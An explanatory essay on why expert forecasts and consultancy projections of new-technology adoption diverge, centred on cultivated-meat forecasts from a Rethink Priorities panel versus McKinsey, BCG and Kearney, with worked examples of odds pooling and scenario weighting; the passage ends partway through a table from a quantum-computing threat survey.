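# Why expert forecasts and consultancy projections of a new technology's adoption differ so widely

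## What an expert elicitation and a consultancy projection are

In an expert elicitation, researchers follow a structured procedure to get numerical judgements, usually probabilities or ranges, from people they have selected. In a consultancy projection, a consulting or market-research firm publishes an estimate of a technology's future sales or value, usually with several scenarios that each describe one possible future worked out from stated conditions. The two can differ widely, as they do for cultivated meat, which producers grow from animal cells in a vessel. The panel in Rethink Priorities' *Forecasts estimate limited cultured meat production through 2050* put a 3% chance on sales above one million tonnes in any twelve months before the end of 2031. *Cultivated meat*, an article by Brennan, Katz and colleagues (2021) for the consultancy McKinsey, described a high-growth case of 2.1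 million tonnes in 2030.

### What there is to count

"Scale of adoption" can mean several things, and these measures can diverge for a product that hardly sells yet. For a food, it might be tonnes sold, revenue, or the share of all meat eaten. For software, it might be the share of working hours in which people use it. Economists may prefer the value at stake, meaning the benefit that users could gain, which can be much larger than what the sellers earn.

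Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises charitable funders, asked its panel about tonnes of cultivated meat because prices can mislead, since a start-up with investors' money can sell small amounts at a loss for years. Approvals and claimed costs don't show much about adoption either. Seinkmane (2025), in *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasts estimate limited cultured meat production through 2050"*, counted at least eight approved cultivated products and claimed costs below $20 a kilogram, but a product can have both and still sell in very small amounts. Forecasts also depend on what counts as cultivated meat. Brennan and colleagues describe a chicken product in Singapore that was more than 70% cultivated cells, and an Israeli firm that mixed cultivated fat into plant protein. A rule that counts only products made mostly of animal cells would include the chicken but may well leave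 out the blend.

People who agree on the number can still disagree about whether it is large. Rethink Priorities gives the example of 100,000 tonnes a year, which would disappoint someone hoping to end factory farming but might suit a company selling cultured tuna very well.

Past sales cannot settle a forecast of a new technology's adoption because there are almost none. Muehlhauser (2021), in *Superforecasting in a nutshell*, contrasts predicting whether a new product will succeed with predicting when an Amazon parcel will arrive, which the company can base on an enormous record of earlier parcels. Bistline (2014), in *Energy technology expert elicitations*, notes that each breakthrough is unique, so planners often have no trend to extend. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes the same problem for new kinds of geothermal plant, which have been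 deployed too little to fit a cost curve.

A few years of sales would help less than one might expect. Successful products tend to follow an S-shaped adoption curve, with slow growth at first, then a steep climb, then a flattening as the product nears its ceiling. The usual formula is the logistic curve:

share in year t = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

K is the ceiling, r the speed of growth, and m the year in which the product reaches half its ceiling. Suppose two products each hold 0.05% of their markets and grow at r = 0.5, which is about 65% a year at the start. One will level off at 5% of its market and the other at 50%. After five years they hold 0.55% and 0.60%, a difference that a sales survey could easily miss. After twenty years they hold 5% and 48%. The early data are therefore almost useless for estimating the ceiling, which is what everyone wants to know. The curve also describes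 only products that take off, and a product that will stall at 0.05% looks the same as the others until it stalls.

### How an elicitation works

Morgan, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, defines the method as seeking carefully reasoned judgements from experts about an uncertain quantity in their own field, often as probability distributions. He warns that the further a question moves from natural science towards how individuals and societies behave, the more one should doubt that anyone has predictive expertise. This matters for adoption. A biologist can judge whether cells will grow at a given density, but it is less clear that anyone has the expertise to predict whether a hundred million people will eat them.

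*The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* (Knol, Slottje and colleagues, 2010) divides expert elicitation into seven steps, from identifying the type of uncertainty to writing the report. For a technology forecast, most of the work is choosing the experts, writing the question, and collecting and combining the answers.

Morgan wants a panel to cover all the main schools of thought in a field, rather than form a representative sample, as in a poll, since a lone outlier may turn out to be right. Bistline adds that engineers who understand a machine may know little about commodity prices or factory economics, so a panel on future costs also needs cost specialists. Organisers differ over how much subject knowledge they want. Rethink Priorities paid five highly ranked forecasters from the forecasting website Metaculus and one cultured-meat scientist. Murphy, Rosenberg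 and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, instead recruited 339 experts from computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy, plus 60 "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests) for comparison. Who accepts the invitation matters too. In the AI panel's first survey, 28% of the expert respondents had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it does most good, compared with 14% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues gave this group less weight to correct for the difference and saw no meaningful change in the results.

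The next step is to write a question that someone can settle later, which needs a quantity, a threshold, a date and a source. Rethink Priorities asked for the probability that, within some twelve-month period before the end of 2031, producers would sell more than 100,000 tonnes of meat, at any price, with over 51% of it grown directly from animal cells. For the source, *PQs*, a working list of cultivated-meat questions, points to statistics like those the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization publishes. The AI panel's question about work hours, reproduced in Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030*, uses a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis study as the measure, and an appointed panel can pick a similar one if needed. Metaculus advises its question writers to make the title match the conditions for settling, which is harder than it looks. Murphy and colleagues had to drop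 a question about AI in school lessons because too many people misread it.

Words like "likely" are too vague to replace numbers. Morgan reports that when members of a US Environmental Protection Agency advisory committee assigned probabilities to "likely", the lowest probability they would accept ranged over four orders of magnitude.

An elicitation normally aims at an unconditional forecast, which states how likely an outcome is with all the obstacles included, but some answers still depend on conditions. Rethink Priorities told its forecasters to assume that no transformative AI would arrive first. Sometimes experts assume a condition without stating it. Bistline cites an elicitation in which experts expected nuclear reactors to cost more in 2030 than they did at the time, and it was impossible to tell from the answers alone whether they had in mind lost know-how, more expensive materials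 or tighter regulation.

Morgan illustrates how to collect the answers with a colleague's drive to the airport. He asks for the longest it could take, and the colleague says 45 minutes. When Morgan asks whether it has ever taken longer, the colleague remembers a 60-minute trip that made him miss a flight, and raises his maximum to 65. Morgan then asks for the minimum, and after that for the chance that the drive would take less or more than various times. He asks for the best estimate last, because people who begin with a best guess stay too close to it.

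Online panels do a simpler version of this by asking for percentiles. In the AI panel, the median expert's central forecast was that generative AI would assist 18% of US work hours in 2030. The 25th-percentile forecast was 9%, meaning the typical expert saw a 75% chance that the figure would be at least 9%. The organisers also ask for reasons, so readers can see what a forecast is based on. Rethink Priorities gave each forecaster 15 hours and hid the other forecasters' numbers.

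Murphy and colleagues tie rewards to proper scoring rules, payment formulas under which people expect to do best by stating what they believe. One such rule, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gave 70% to something that happened loses 0.09, and one who gave 40% loses 0.36. Over many questions, the scores also reflect calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. About one in ten of the events a well-calibrated person calls 10% likely will happen. Calibration varies widely among experts. A writer in Resources describes some whose "90 percent certain" ranges contain the true value less than a tenth of the time.

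That leaves aggregation, the rule by which several forecasts become one. Murphy and colleagues mostly report the median expert. Rethink Priorities took the geometric mean of the odds, where the odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. Say three forecasters give 40%, 10% and 1%. Their plain average is 17%. To pool the odds instead:

1. Turn each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p). This gives 0.667, 0.111 and 0.0101.
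2. Multiply them, which gives 0.00075, and take the cube root (there are three forecasters), which gives 0.091.
3. Turn the result back into a probability, 0.091 / 1.091, or about 8%.

The pooled figure is half the average because the rule gives more weight to a confident "almost certainly not". If the third forecaster moved from 1% to 0.1%, the average would fall only from 17.0% to 16.7%, while the pooled figure would halve again to 4%. That makes sense if the third forecaster knows something, but if he is merely stubborn, one person can pull down the whole panel's figure. A forecast of exactly zero would make the pooled figure zero whatever the others forecast.

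*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues the opposite, using the example of two experts, one at 10% and one at 1%, and a listener who has no idea which to trust. If each is equally likely to be right, the ordinary laws of probability give 5.5%, while the geometric mean of odds gives about 3%. Morgan generally prefers to show the spread of experts' forecasts rather than combine them, because a blend of forecasts from people who hold different theories may represent nobody's view.

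Delphi surveys, opinion polls and prediction markets are closely related to expert elicitation. A Delphi survey questions experts anonymously over two or more rounds and shows them the group's answers in between. *Technology Foresight for Public Funding of Innovation* (Dannemand Andersen, Bevolo and Ilevbare, 2023) describes a Korean example in which 2,147 experts judged 241 future technologies in the first round and 1,617 returned for the second. An opinion poll estimates what a population thinks, and often no later event could show whether the answers were right. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out according to what happens, and the price serves as the group's probability. Manifold, whose users trade in play money, runs the AI panel's work-hours question as a prediction market.

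### How a consultancy projection works

A consultancy projection usually starts from a market that already exists. Brennan and colleagues begin with all animal protein, which they expect to reach 531 million tonnes by 2030. They then consider how much of it the new product could take, and their upper figure is about half of one percent. A price turns tonnes into dollars. In the high-growth case the sum runs roughly like this:

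531 million tonnes × 0.4% × $12 a kilogram ≈ $25 billion

The $12 follows from their sales and tonnage figures. The size of the total market is fairly certain, since people already eat several hundred million tonnes of meat a year and that amount changes slowly, so nearly all the uncertainty in this calculation comes from the share and the price.

To forecast the price, the forecaster needs an estimate of future costs. This can come from a reference class, the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as comparable to the current one. Brennan and colleagues use human genome sequencing, where costs fell by an average of 45% a year between 2001 and 2021, and calculate that cultivated meat on the same path would match conventional meat by 2030. Their reference class contains only one case, in which costs fell very quickly. The estimate can also come from a techno-economic analysis, an engineering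 calculation of what a product would cost to make under specified process conditions. Just Food's *Cell-based meat could be cost-competitive by 2030* reported that an analysis by the Dutch research group CE Delft put the cost at a large future plant at $5.66 a kilogram by 2030. Such a figure is the estimated cost if the plant runs as the model assumes, and doesn't include how likely that is. Elicitation panels use both methods. Rethink Priorities put a lot of weight on techno-economic analyses, and its forecasters argued at length over reference classes.

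After the arithmetic, Brennan and colleagues list consumer acceptance, risks to health and jobs, cost, policy and supply as the drivers of adoption. They then set out three cases. In the low case, cultivated meat replaces only processed products such as burgers and sausages, and sells only in North America, Europe and some Asia-Pacific countries. The medium case adds whole cuts in the same places. The high case adds more variety and other big meat-eating countries, including China, Brazil and India. The cases differ in which kinds of meat the product can imitate and where it sells. All three assume that the factories work and people buy the meat, and even the low case comes to $5 billion.

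Brennan and colleagues attach no probabilities to these cases. Knol and colleagues distinguish uncertainty that a forecaster can express as a probability distribution from scenarios, which give a range of plausible events without definite information about their relative likelihood. Nothing in how the cases were constructed supports reading "low", "medium" and "high" as something like the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles.

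The headline figure comes last, and here it is the high one. Brennan and colleagues write that the market "could reach" $25 billion by 2030. The trade site Green Queen dropped the "could" in its headline, *Cell-Based Meat Market To Reach $25 Billion By 2030, Says McKinsey Report*.

Market-research firms often publish just a starting value, a final value and the compound annual growth rate, the constant yearly rate that would turn the first value into the second. The formula is (final / starting)^(1/years) − 1. A market that goes from $100 million to $10 billion in ten years grows at about 58% a year. If it started at $10 million instead, the rate would be about 100%. For a product that hardly sells, the starting value is a guess, so a growth rate that looks precise can mean very little.

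### Who commissions them and who reads them

Brennan and colleagues wrote for food and pharmaceutical companies, flavour and fragrance makers, engineering and construction firms, and investors. Firms like these hire consultancies, so a free article is partly an advertisement. Market-research firms sell their reports. In both cases, the typical reader is deciding whether to enter a market and wants to know how large it could be.

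Elicitations more often serve public bodies that must decide before the science is settled. Knol and colleagues name the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the European Environment Agency and the US Environmental Protection Agency among the users, and *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* sets out methods for bodies that assess new treatments. Bistline describes a US Department of Energy office that ran elicitations on 40 technologies to help it divide its research budget. Charitable funders also use them. Rethink Priorities wanted to know whether donors concerned about farmed animals should fund efforts to speed up cultivated meat. *Rethinking the future of cultured meat*, by the organisers of a later review, says that Rethink Priorities' forecasts may have helped to reduce support and funding for the technology.

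## Two forecasts of cultivated meat compared

Two forecasts of cultivated meat can be compared unusually directly. Brennan and colleagues published McKinsey's scenarios in June 2021, and Rethink Priorities collected its panel's probabilities that October and November and released them in 2022. Both forecasts were in tonnes, and McKinsey's 2030 figures fall a year before the panel's first deadline, the end of 2031. The industry sold almost nothing at the time. Its first commercial sale was in a Singapore restaurant in December 2020. Neil Dullaghan of Rethink Priorities estimated in *How Much Cultured Meat Will There be by 2050?*, an essay for the forecasting site Metaculus, that the producer may have made only a couple of hundred kilograms for sale there in all of 2021.

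### What the consultancies projected

McKinsey's three cases come with figures for 2025 as well as 2030.

| Case | What it replaces, and where | Tonnes in 2025 | Tonnes in 2030 | Sales in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Processed meat; North America, Europe, parts of Asia-Pacific | 1,000 | 400,000 | $5 billion |
| Medium | Processed meat and whole cuts; the same regions | 40,000 | 1.5 million | $20 billion |
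| High | A wide variety of both; also China, Brazil, India | 75,000 | 2.1 million | $25 billion |

The low case needs the fastest growth, a 400-fold rise in five years compared with 28-fold in the high case, because it starts from so little. Brennan and colleagues acknowledged how hard this would be, writing that reaching even 1% of the world's protein market would take tens of billions of dollars. They expected companies to spend much of the decade proving that the business could work. They called the likely market share modest, but 0.4% of the world's meat is still about two million tonnes.

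McKinsey's chart pairs $25 billion with 2.1 million tonnes, but its text gives 1.5 million. This matters little here, since the panel thought either figure very unlikely. What McKinsey counts as a tonne matters more, because a blended burger might contain only a little cultivated meat. Brennan and colleagues estimate that 1.5 million tonnes would need 220 to 440 million litres of bioreactors, the vessels in which the cells grow. The plant that CE Delft modelled would make 10,000 tonnes of pure cell paste a year with 2.3 million litres. At that rate, 1.5 million tonnes would need about 345 million litres, near the middle of McKinsey's range. McKinsey's tonnes therefore seem to be tonnes of cells, as the panel's mostly are, so blending probably doesn't explain the gap between the two forecasts. Both capacity estimates are far above the drug industry's entire cell-culture capacity, which McKinsey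 put at 10 to 20 million litres.

Boston Consulting Group (BCG) had published its own projection three months earlier, with the investment firm Blue Horizon. Witte, Obloj and colleagues (2021), in *Food for Thought*, expected people to eat 6 million tonnes of protein grown from animal cells in 2035. Their model depends on the year in which a product matches ordinary meat in taste, texture and price, which they put at 2032 for animal cells. Consumption grows at its current rate until that year, at double that rate for the next five years, and then at about 5% a year. Cultivated meat had no existing growth rate, so the early growth must be an assumption. Working back from 6 million tonnes with the growth rates in their chart gives about 116,000 tonnes in 2030 and about 9,000 in 2025. The 2030 figure is also the low end of Dullaghan's range for the consultancies in that year.

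*Food for Thought* forecast in its main scenario that alternatives would "very likely" supply 11% of the world's protein by 2035. That figure hardly depends on cultivated meat, since animal cells account for only 6 of the 97 million tonnes of alternative protein. Without them, the share would still be a little over 10%. In the other two scenarios, the share is 16% and 22%. BCG, in an article about the report, described the effect of changing the assumptions as "mostly on the upside".

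The boldest projection came from the consultancy A.T. Kearney in 2019. *How Will Cultured Meat and Meat Alternatives Disrupt the Agricultural and Food Industry?* projected that cultured meat would make up 10% of the global meat market in 2030, 22% in 2035 and 35% in 2040. At the time, no company had sold any cultured meat, and investors had put about $50 million into the field. The headline of FoodIngredientsFirst's *Slaughter-free is the future* gave a figure of 60% of all meat products by 2040, which combines the cultured and plant-based shares.

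Kearney's shares are by value. A tenth of its $1,400 billion market is $140 billion, more than five times McKinsey's high case for the same year. Converting that to tonnes requires a price. Dullaghan and his colleague Linch Zhang write in the fuller version of the Rethink Priorities report that Kearney, in a later paper, cited experts who expected $40 a kilogram by 2032. At that price, $140 billion buys 3.5 million tonnes, and the 2035 share comes to 8.8 million. These figures are also the upper ends of the ranges Dullaghan calculated for the consultancies. If cultivated meat sold for the same price as other meat, a tenth of the market would be nearer 40 million tonnes, and producing that much would take 4,000 plants of the size CE Delft modelled.

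The consultancies' projections for 2030 differ among themselves by a factor of 30, from 116,000 tonnes to 3.5 million. BCG's figure is less than a third of McKinsey's low case.

### What the panel answered

Dullaghan and Zhang wrote 29 questions. About half concerned tonnes sold, and the rest covered possible signs of progress, such as public funding, the number of researchers, the price of ingredients and whether a big fast-food chain would put the product on its menu. Their first volume threshold was 50 million tonnes in 2051, which they estimated would be 5 to 7% of all meat demand by then. They added one million tonnes as a sign that the industry had outgrown its start-up stage, then set thresholds ten times lower and ten times higher than that. The lowest, 100,000 tonnes, is about as much plant-based meat as Americans ate in 2020, and about 0.02% of the world's meat and seafood.

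The pooled figures combine eight forecasts, six that Dullaghan and Zhang paid for and two of their own. They state this in the version on the Effective Altruism Forum, but the summary on Rethink Priorities' website omits it. A quarter of the panel had therefore written the questions and chosen the background reading. These two were also the only members who talked to each other. They forecast separately, compared answers and then revised them.

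Including the authors' own forecasts seems to have made little difference. Dullaghan recalculated the results without his and found them "similarly low" for large volumes. His forecasts for 2051 had been 7 to 12 percentage points below the panel's, while those for earlier years were about the same. He does not report the results without both authors' forecasts.

The table sets the panel's probabilities beside the consultancies' figures. Each projection stands in the row of the highest threshold it passes.

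| Tonnes sold in twelve months | Panel: before end of 2031 | Before end of 2036 | Before end of 2051 | Consultancy projections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100,000 | 15% | 22% | 46% | Witte and colleagues, 2030: 116,000 (implied); Brennan and colleagues, low, 2030: 400,000 |
| Over 1 million | 3% | 9% | 31% | Brennan and colleagues, medium and high, 2030: 1.5 and 2.1 million; Kearney, 2030: 3.5 million at $40/kg; Witte and colleagues, 2035: 6 million |
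| Over 10 million | Not asked | 3% | 18% | Kearney, 2040: 16 million at $40/kg |
| Over 50 million | Not asked | Not asked | 9% | None |

McKinsey's low case is 400,000 tonnes, but the panel gave the industry only a 15% chance of reaching 100,000 tonnes, even with an extra year. The panel gave no estimate for 400,000 tonnes, but a smooth curve between its 15% and 3% estimates would put the chance at about 6%. McKinsey's medium and high cases both fall in the top 3% of the panel's forecast. BCG's 2030 figure is closer, only just over the lowest threshold, but BCG projects 6 million tonnes by 2035, and the panel gave a 9% chance of reaching 1 million tonnes by the end of 2036.

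The panel gave a 54% chance that cultured meat sales would still be under 100,000 tonnes a year in 2051. Kearney had expected cultured meat to earn more than a third of the world's meat revenue in 2040.

Price explains some of the panel's caution. Its 15% for 2031 covers sales at any price, and the figure falls to 6% for meat that sells wholesale at under $10 a kilogram on average. McKinsey's revenue and tonnage imply an average price a little above $10 a kilogram in all three cases, so the 15% is the fairer comparison.

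A reader of the forum version argued that dropping the assumption of no transformative AI would change the numbers a lot, and offered to bet against most of the estimates. Zhang replied that the assumption suited funders, who have no reason to pay for cultivated meat if AI solves the problem. He accepted that readers could easily have mistaken the figures for an overall forecast and took the blame for that. Dullaghan then moved the caveat to the summary.

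At least some of the forecasters knew what the consultancies had written. Forecaster 2 (the panel's members are anonymous) called the McKinsey and Kearney analysis "pretty optimistic and slightly weak", though not crazy, and had also lowered the companies' own estimates to correct for optimism. The panel argued mostly about biology. Forecaster 1, the most optimistic, put a 92% chance on cultivated meat passing 100,000 tonnes by 2051, and would change that only if the technology turned out to be as hard as nuclear fusion. Forecaster 4 thought an animal was already a well-optimised bioreactor and so hard to beat. Forecaster 3 put a 40% chance on companies failing to develop suitable cells and a 25% chance on their failing to keep the vessels sterile at an acceptable cost. If those risks are independent, the chance of avoiding both is 45%.

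The forecasts also depended on how much each person trusted a pessimistic techno-economic analysis by the engineer David Humbird. Forecaster 1 never mentioned it, while Forecaster 4 cited it as the main reason for doubt. Forecaster 2 thought the published cost analyses were at least 50% likely to be broadly correct and lowered some high figures because of them. Across all the volume questions, the highest and lowest answers differed by an average of 48 percentage points.

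Dullaghan's own reasoning relied more on production capacity. He calculated that duplicating the drug industry's entire cell-culture capacity would yield about 87,000 tonnes a year, which is below the lowest threshold. The largest announced plant would make 8,000 tonnes. To expect 100,000 tonnes by 2030, he would have wanted at least ten 10,000-tonne plants before 2028, and nobody had plans for even one. Still, the drug industry was smaller than he had expected, and reaching 100,000 tonnes within a lifetime did not seem to him a monumental feat. He even thought it possible within 15 years if someone as rich as Elon Musk made it a goal and accepted enormous losses. The panel's 22% for 2036 therefore reflects what its members expected people to do, as well as what they thought engineers could achieve.

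Ordinary Metaculus users, answering older questions on the site, gave far higher numbers at about the same time. They expected American sales of cultivated meat products to reach $7.4 billion in 2030, and the lowest supermarket price of a half-cultivated product to be $11 a kilogram in 2029. Dullaghan divided the sales by the price and got about 670,000 tonnes for the United States alone, which would put these users closer to McKinsey than to his panel. But the revenue question counted any product with at least 1% cultivated meat, so the volume of mostly cultivated meat behind that forecast could be far smaller. The result does show that users of a forecasting site can produce numbers as large as a consultancy's when the question is loosely defined.

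### What the evaluators objected to

In 2025 The Unjournal, a project that commissions public evaluations of research, asked two specialists to review the Rethink Priorities forecasts. Both rated the forecasts well, at 85 and 70 out of 100, but thought them too pessimistic. Manheim (2025), in *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasts estimate limited cultured meat production through 2050"*, found only minor faults in how Rethink Priorities ran the exercise but major faults in how it framed the results. He noted that he had formed his view of the subject before the forecasts existed.

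He first argued that the panel was so small that changing one or two members could have moved the results a long way. A pooled figure without a range doesn't show this. Two of the forecasters had assigned a probability above 40% to the largest threshold, 50 million tonnes by 2051, while the pooled figure Rethink Priorities reported was 9%.

Some of the drop comes from the pooling rule. Manheim thought the geometric mean of odds was a reasonable choice, but noted that it came out below the plain average on almost every question. As a rough reconstruction, suppose the two optimists were at exactly 40% and the other six forecasters all agreed with one another. Those six would have to be at about 5% for the pooled figure to be 9%. The plain average of the eight would then be about 14%, and higher still if the six were spread out. A funder might well act differently on 14% than on 9%, but either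 figure would mean the panel thought it probably wouldn't happen, and neither shows that the group had split into two camps.

Manheim also regretted that the six paid forecasters never got to discuss their answers, because good forecasting teams do well partly by arguing over one another's reasoning. The published comments support his point. Forecaster 5 justified a 27% chance of a million tonnes by 2051 by assuming that sales would reach 100,000 tonnes by 2045 and then grow at 15% a year. At that rate, sales would reach only about 230,000 tonnes by 2051. Reaching a million would have needed growth of about 47% a year, and a second reader would probably have spotted the error. None of the forecasters noticed that a question about the price of amino acids, which the cells need as food, wrongly included much more expensive proteins. Neil and Linch found that mistake themselves and warned that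 it might have biased the answers.

Manheim found another problem in the background reading. A table gave the price of a growth factor, one of the proteins that make cells multiply, in the wrong unit, which he said overstated one estimate a thousandfold. Rethink Priorities replied that this looked like a typing error and might have had a small influence. The reply's author doubted that it was critical, because it was unclear who had read the table and a quick check found only one forecaster's comments on input prices. That is a reasonable answer as far as it goes, but the uncertainty about who read the table is not very reassuring, since the background reading was meant to help people with no training in the subject.

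His larger objection concerned luxury products. Companies often begin by selling an expensive version of a new technology to a few buyers, as Tesla did with its sports car, and use the income to bring costs down. A company could make a profit selling tiny amounts of cultivated foie gras or tuna at a high price, but this would count as a failure in a forecast of mass-market tonnage. The panel's questions did cover such products, because they counted sales at any price, and more than half of the 15% for 2031 depends on meat that costs over $10 a kilogram. But the lowest threshold was 100,000 tonnes, so the results would not distinguish a small, profitable industry from a failed one. When a reader asked about the thresholds, Dullaghan replied that they had left out volumes such as 10,000 tonnes mostly to avoid overloading forecasters, who already had 29 questions.

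Seinkmane, a biologist who works on growing food from cells, objected to the 51% minimum for cultivated cells. She would count the cultivated part of every product, with no minimum, because companies will probably start with blends and may stay with them. Dullaghan and Zhang had chosen the 51% rule because they thought meat-eaters would give up ordinary meat only for something very close to it. They conceded that volumes of blended products might be higher, and put a question with a 20% minimum into a public tournament on Metaculus. Seinkmane's rule is better for measuring whether the industry is growing, but it probably makes little difference to the comparison between the panel and McKinsey if McKinsey's figures are in tonnes of cells.

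Manheim also questioned Rethink Priorities' conclusion that consumer approval did not look like a major constraint. Rethink Priorities based this on the panel's forecasts of a 69% chance that most people surveyed would be willing to try the product and an 18% chance of mass protests against it. But the forecasters answered both questions on the assumption that companies had already produced 10,000 tonnes. If companies have produced that much, consumers have probably not rejected the product, so the answers can't show whether they will.

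The evaluators still did not side with the consultancies. Like the panel, Manheim expected the industry not to reach 100,000 tonnes by 2031, and he agreed that the evidence did not support the optimistic predictions that industry and consultancies had made for the next decade or two. But he thought the panel's 46% probability of passing 100,000 tonnes by 2051 was far too low.

### What the industry has done since

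McKinsey's medium and high cases for 2025 were too high by a factor of at least 50, and its low case of 1,000 tonnes was almost certainly too high as well. The 9,000 tonnes implied by BCG's growth rates was also far too high. Manheim reported that by September 2025 one company, Vow, was making cultivated pâté and foie gras at close to $100 a kilogram. Vow had completed a half-tonne batch and claimed that it could produce more than a tonne a week. At one tonne a week, it would have taken about 20 companies like Vow to reach McKinsey's low case and more than 1,400 to reach the high one. Upside Foods (chicken) and Wildtype (salmon) were each aiming for 25 to 250 tonnes a year. Good Meat had claimed in 2023 that a new plant could make 1,300 tonnes, but Manheim found no evidence that it had. These are claims about capacity, and sales are usually lower.

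The panel made no production forecast for 2025, but it did forecast some signs of progress. It gave a 52% chance that more than 250 researchers would be working on cultivated meat by 2036, which was too pessimistic, since Seinkmane thought the field had passed that number by 2025. But according to Neil and Linch, the forecasters who expected more researchers had not expected noticeably more meat, so this error is weak evidence about their tonnage forecasts. The panel's 15% chance of more than 100,000 tonnes in 2031 now looks too high. In March 2022 Dullaghan wrote that he would raise his forecasts if someone publicly produced a batch of more than 1,000 tonnes within two years, and after three years nobody had. If the industry sold 100 tonnes in 2025, which is a generous estimate, it would have to grow a thousandfold in six years to pass 100,000 tonnes.

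Approvals of cultivated meat came faster than sales. When Rethink Priorities published its forecasts, Singapore was the only country where cultivated meat was legal to buy. By August 2025, Seinkmane had counted eight approvals across the United States, Britain and the Asia-Pacific region. Over the same period, Italy banned production, which directly affected the local company Bruno Cell, and Alabama, Florida and Montana also passed bans.

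Companies raised about $350 million in 2020, according to Brennan and colleagues. By 2025 the industry had raised more than $3 billion in total, but venture capital was in a slump, and Seinkmane cites 2024 funding rounds of only $54 million and $46 million. Public and charitable funding had grown. The Dutch government put $65 million into growing food from cells, Britain's research funder gave £12 million to a centre for the same work, and the Bezos Earth Fund committed $100 million to three centres for alternative proteins. That money pays for research and training. Building ten plants like those CE Delft modelled, enough for 100,000 tonnes a year, would cost about $4.5 billion.

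Believer Meats, the company behind one of the most optimistic cost analyses, closed in December 2025. The Unjournal's *Workshop Summary & Notes* (2026), the organisers' account of an online meeting of 24 specialists in May 2026, warns against treating the closure as a verdict on the analysis, since a company can run out of money or time whatever its process might have cost at full scale. The specialists' estimates of the cost of making a kilogram of cultivated chicken in 2036 ranged from $1 to $100. Most still believed the industry would eventually succeed at scale, but few of the companies can currently raise the tens to hundreds of millions of dollars per plant that they need to move from hired production space to their own factories.

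## The chance of success and the size of the market if it succeeds

McKinsey wrote that sales of cultivated meat could reach $25 billion in 2030, or about 2.1 million tonnes. The panel put the chance of reaching even half that tonnage at 3%. Both can be right, because McKinsey estimated the size of the market if a list of things went well, and the panel estimated the chance that enough of them would.

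### What each statement asserts

An unconditional forecast takes every obstacle into account. A 3% chance of passing a million tonnes by the end of 2031 therefore means a 97% chance of falling short, whether because of contaminated vessels, bankrupt companies, national bans, slow progress or problems that nobody on the panel thought of.

A conditional estimate has the form "if A, then B" and leaves open how likely A is, so someone who thinks A is nearly impossible can still accept the estimate. For example, "if this ticket wins, it pays $10 million" can be true of every ticket in a lottery, even though each one is very unlikely to win.

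The two kinds of statement also have to be tested differently. One outcome can't refute a 3% forecast, but the outcomes of a hundred such forecasts can show whether the forecaster is well calibrated. A conditional estimate can be shown to be wrong only if its conditions are met and the result doesn't follow. If cultivated meat never gets cheap enough to compete with chicken, nobody will be able to test McKinsey's high case. A claim that a market "could reach" a certain size is weaker still, since it is true as long as that size is possible.

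### Joining the two

A rule from probability theory, the law of total probability, connects scenarios to forecasts:

P(outcome) = P(S₁) × P(outcome | S₁) + P(S₂) × P(outcome | S₂) + …

Each S is a scenario, and the upright bar means "given". The scenarios must not overlap, and together they must cover every possibility, so the list has to include failure and delay.

A hypothetical technology has a 10% chance of strong success, a 20% chance of modest success and a 70% chance of failure. Its sales would pass $1 billion in 90% of cases of strong success, 20% of cases of modest success and no cases of failure. The chance of passing $1 billion is then 9% + 4%, or 13%. A reader who saw only the two successful scenarios and treated them as equally likely would estimate 55%.

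Every cultivated meat scenario the consultancies published for 2030 passes 100,000 tonnes, although BCG's only just does. By the rule, their probabilities therefore cannot add up to more than the probability of passing 100,000 tonnes, which the panel put at 15%. Their combined probability should be lower still, because the panel's deadline fell a year later and its 15% also covers futures that match none of the published scenarios. For McKinsey's three cases alone, which start at 400,000 tonnes, the limit is about 6%.

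The panel therefore gave at least an 85% chance to outcomes that no consultancy described. In later answers, it gave a 46% chance that the industry would pass 100,000 tonnes by the end of 2051. So about 31 of the 85 points cover an industry that reaches that level late, and 54 cover one that still hasn't reached it after thirty years.

Applying the same weights to McKinsey's dollar figures gives an average. Weights of 3% for the low case and 1.5% for each of the other two roughly fit the panel's answers. The average is then 3% × $5 billion + 1.5% × $20 billion + 1.5% × $25 billion, or about $0.8 billion. Including outcomes with smaller sales might raise it to $1 billion, which is 1/25 of the headline figure. This average isn't a likely outcome either, since on these numbers sales would most probably be close to zero. A reader who distrusts the panel can use other weights, but some weights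 are needed to calculate an average.

### A probability from 26 experts

A survey and a consultancy projection of quantum computing cover nearly the same decade. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can hold combinations of 0 and 1, and for certain problems it needs far fewer steps than an ordinary computer. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that would factor very large numbers quickly. RSA, a widely used form of public-key encryption, is secure only because ordinary computers cannot factor such numbers quickly.

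Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* surveyed 26 experts, who put the chance of a machine that can break current encryption at 28–49% within ten years and 51–70% within fifteen. The Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body, released the report in March 2026. Mosca and Piani both work for evolutionQ, a quantum-security company.

For the Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024*, Mosca and Piani asked 32 experts how likely it is that someone will build a quantum computer able to factor a 2048-bit number in under 24 hours. The question has stayed the same since the surveys began in 2019. Experts choose one of seven answers, each standing for a range of probabilities, from "extremely unlikely" (under 1%) to "extremely likely" (over 99%). In 2024 they could also add an exact percentage, and 12 did, but the main results use the ranges. Mosca and Piani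 average the answers twice, once using the bottom of each expert's chosen range and once using the top.

Ivezic (2026), a security consultant whose commentary shares the 2025 report's title, gives enough of the ten-year answers to redo the sum.

| Answer | Range | Experts | Total at bottom of range | Total at top of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely likely | 99–100% | 1 | 99 | 100 |
| Very likely | 95–99% | 1 | 95 | 99 |
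| Likely | 70–95% | 4 | 280 | 380 |
| About 50% | 30–70% | 7 | 210 | 490 |
| Unlikely | 5–30% | 6 | 30 | 180 |
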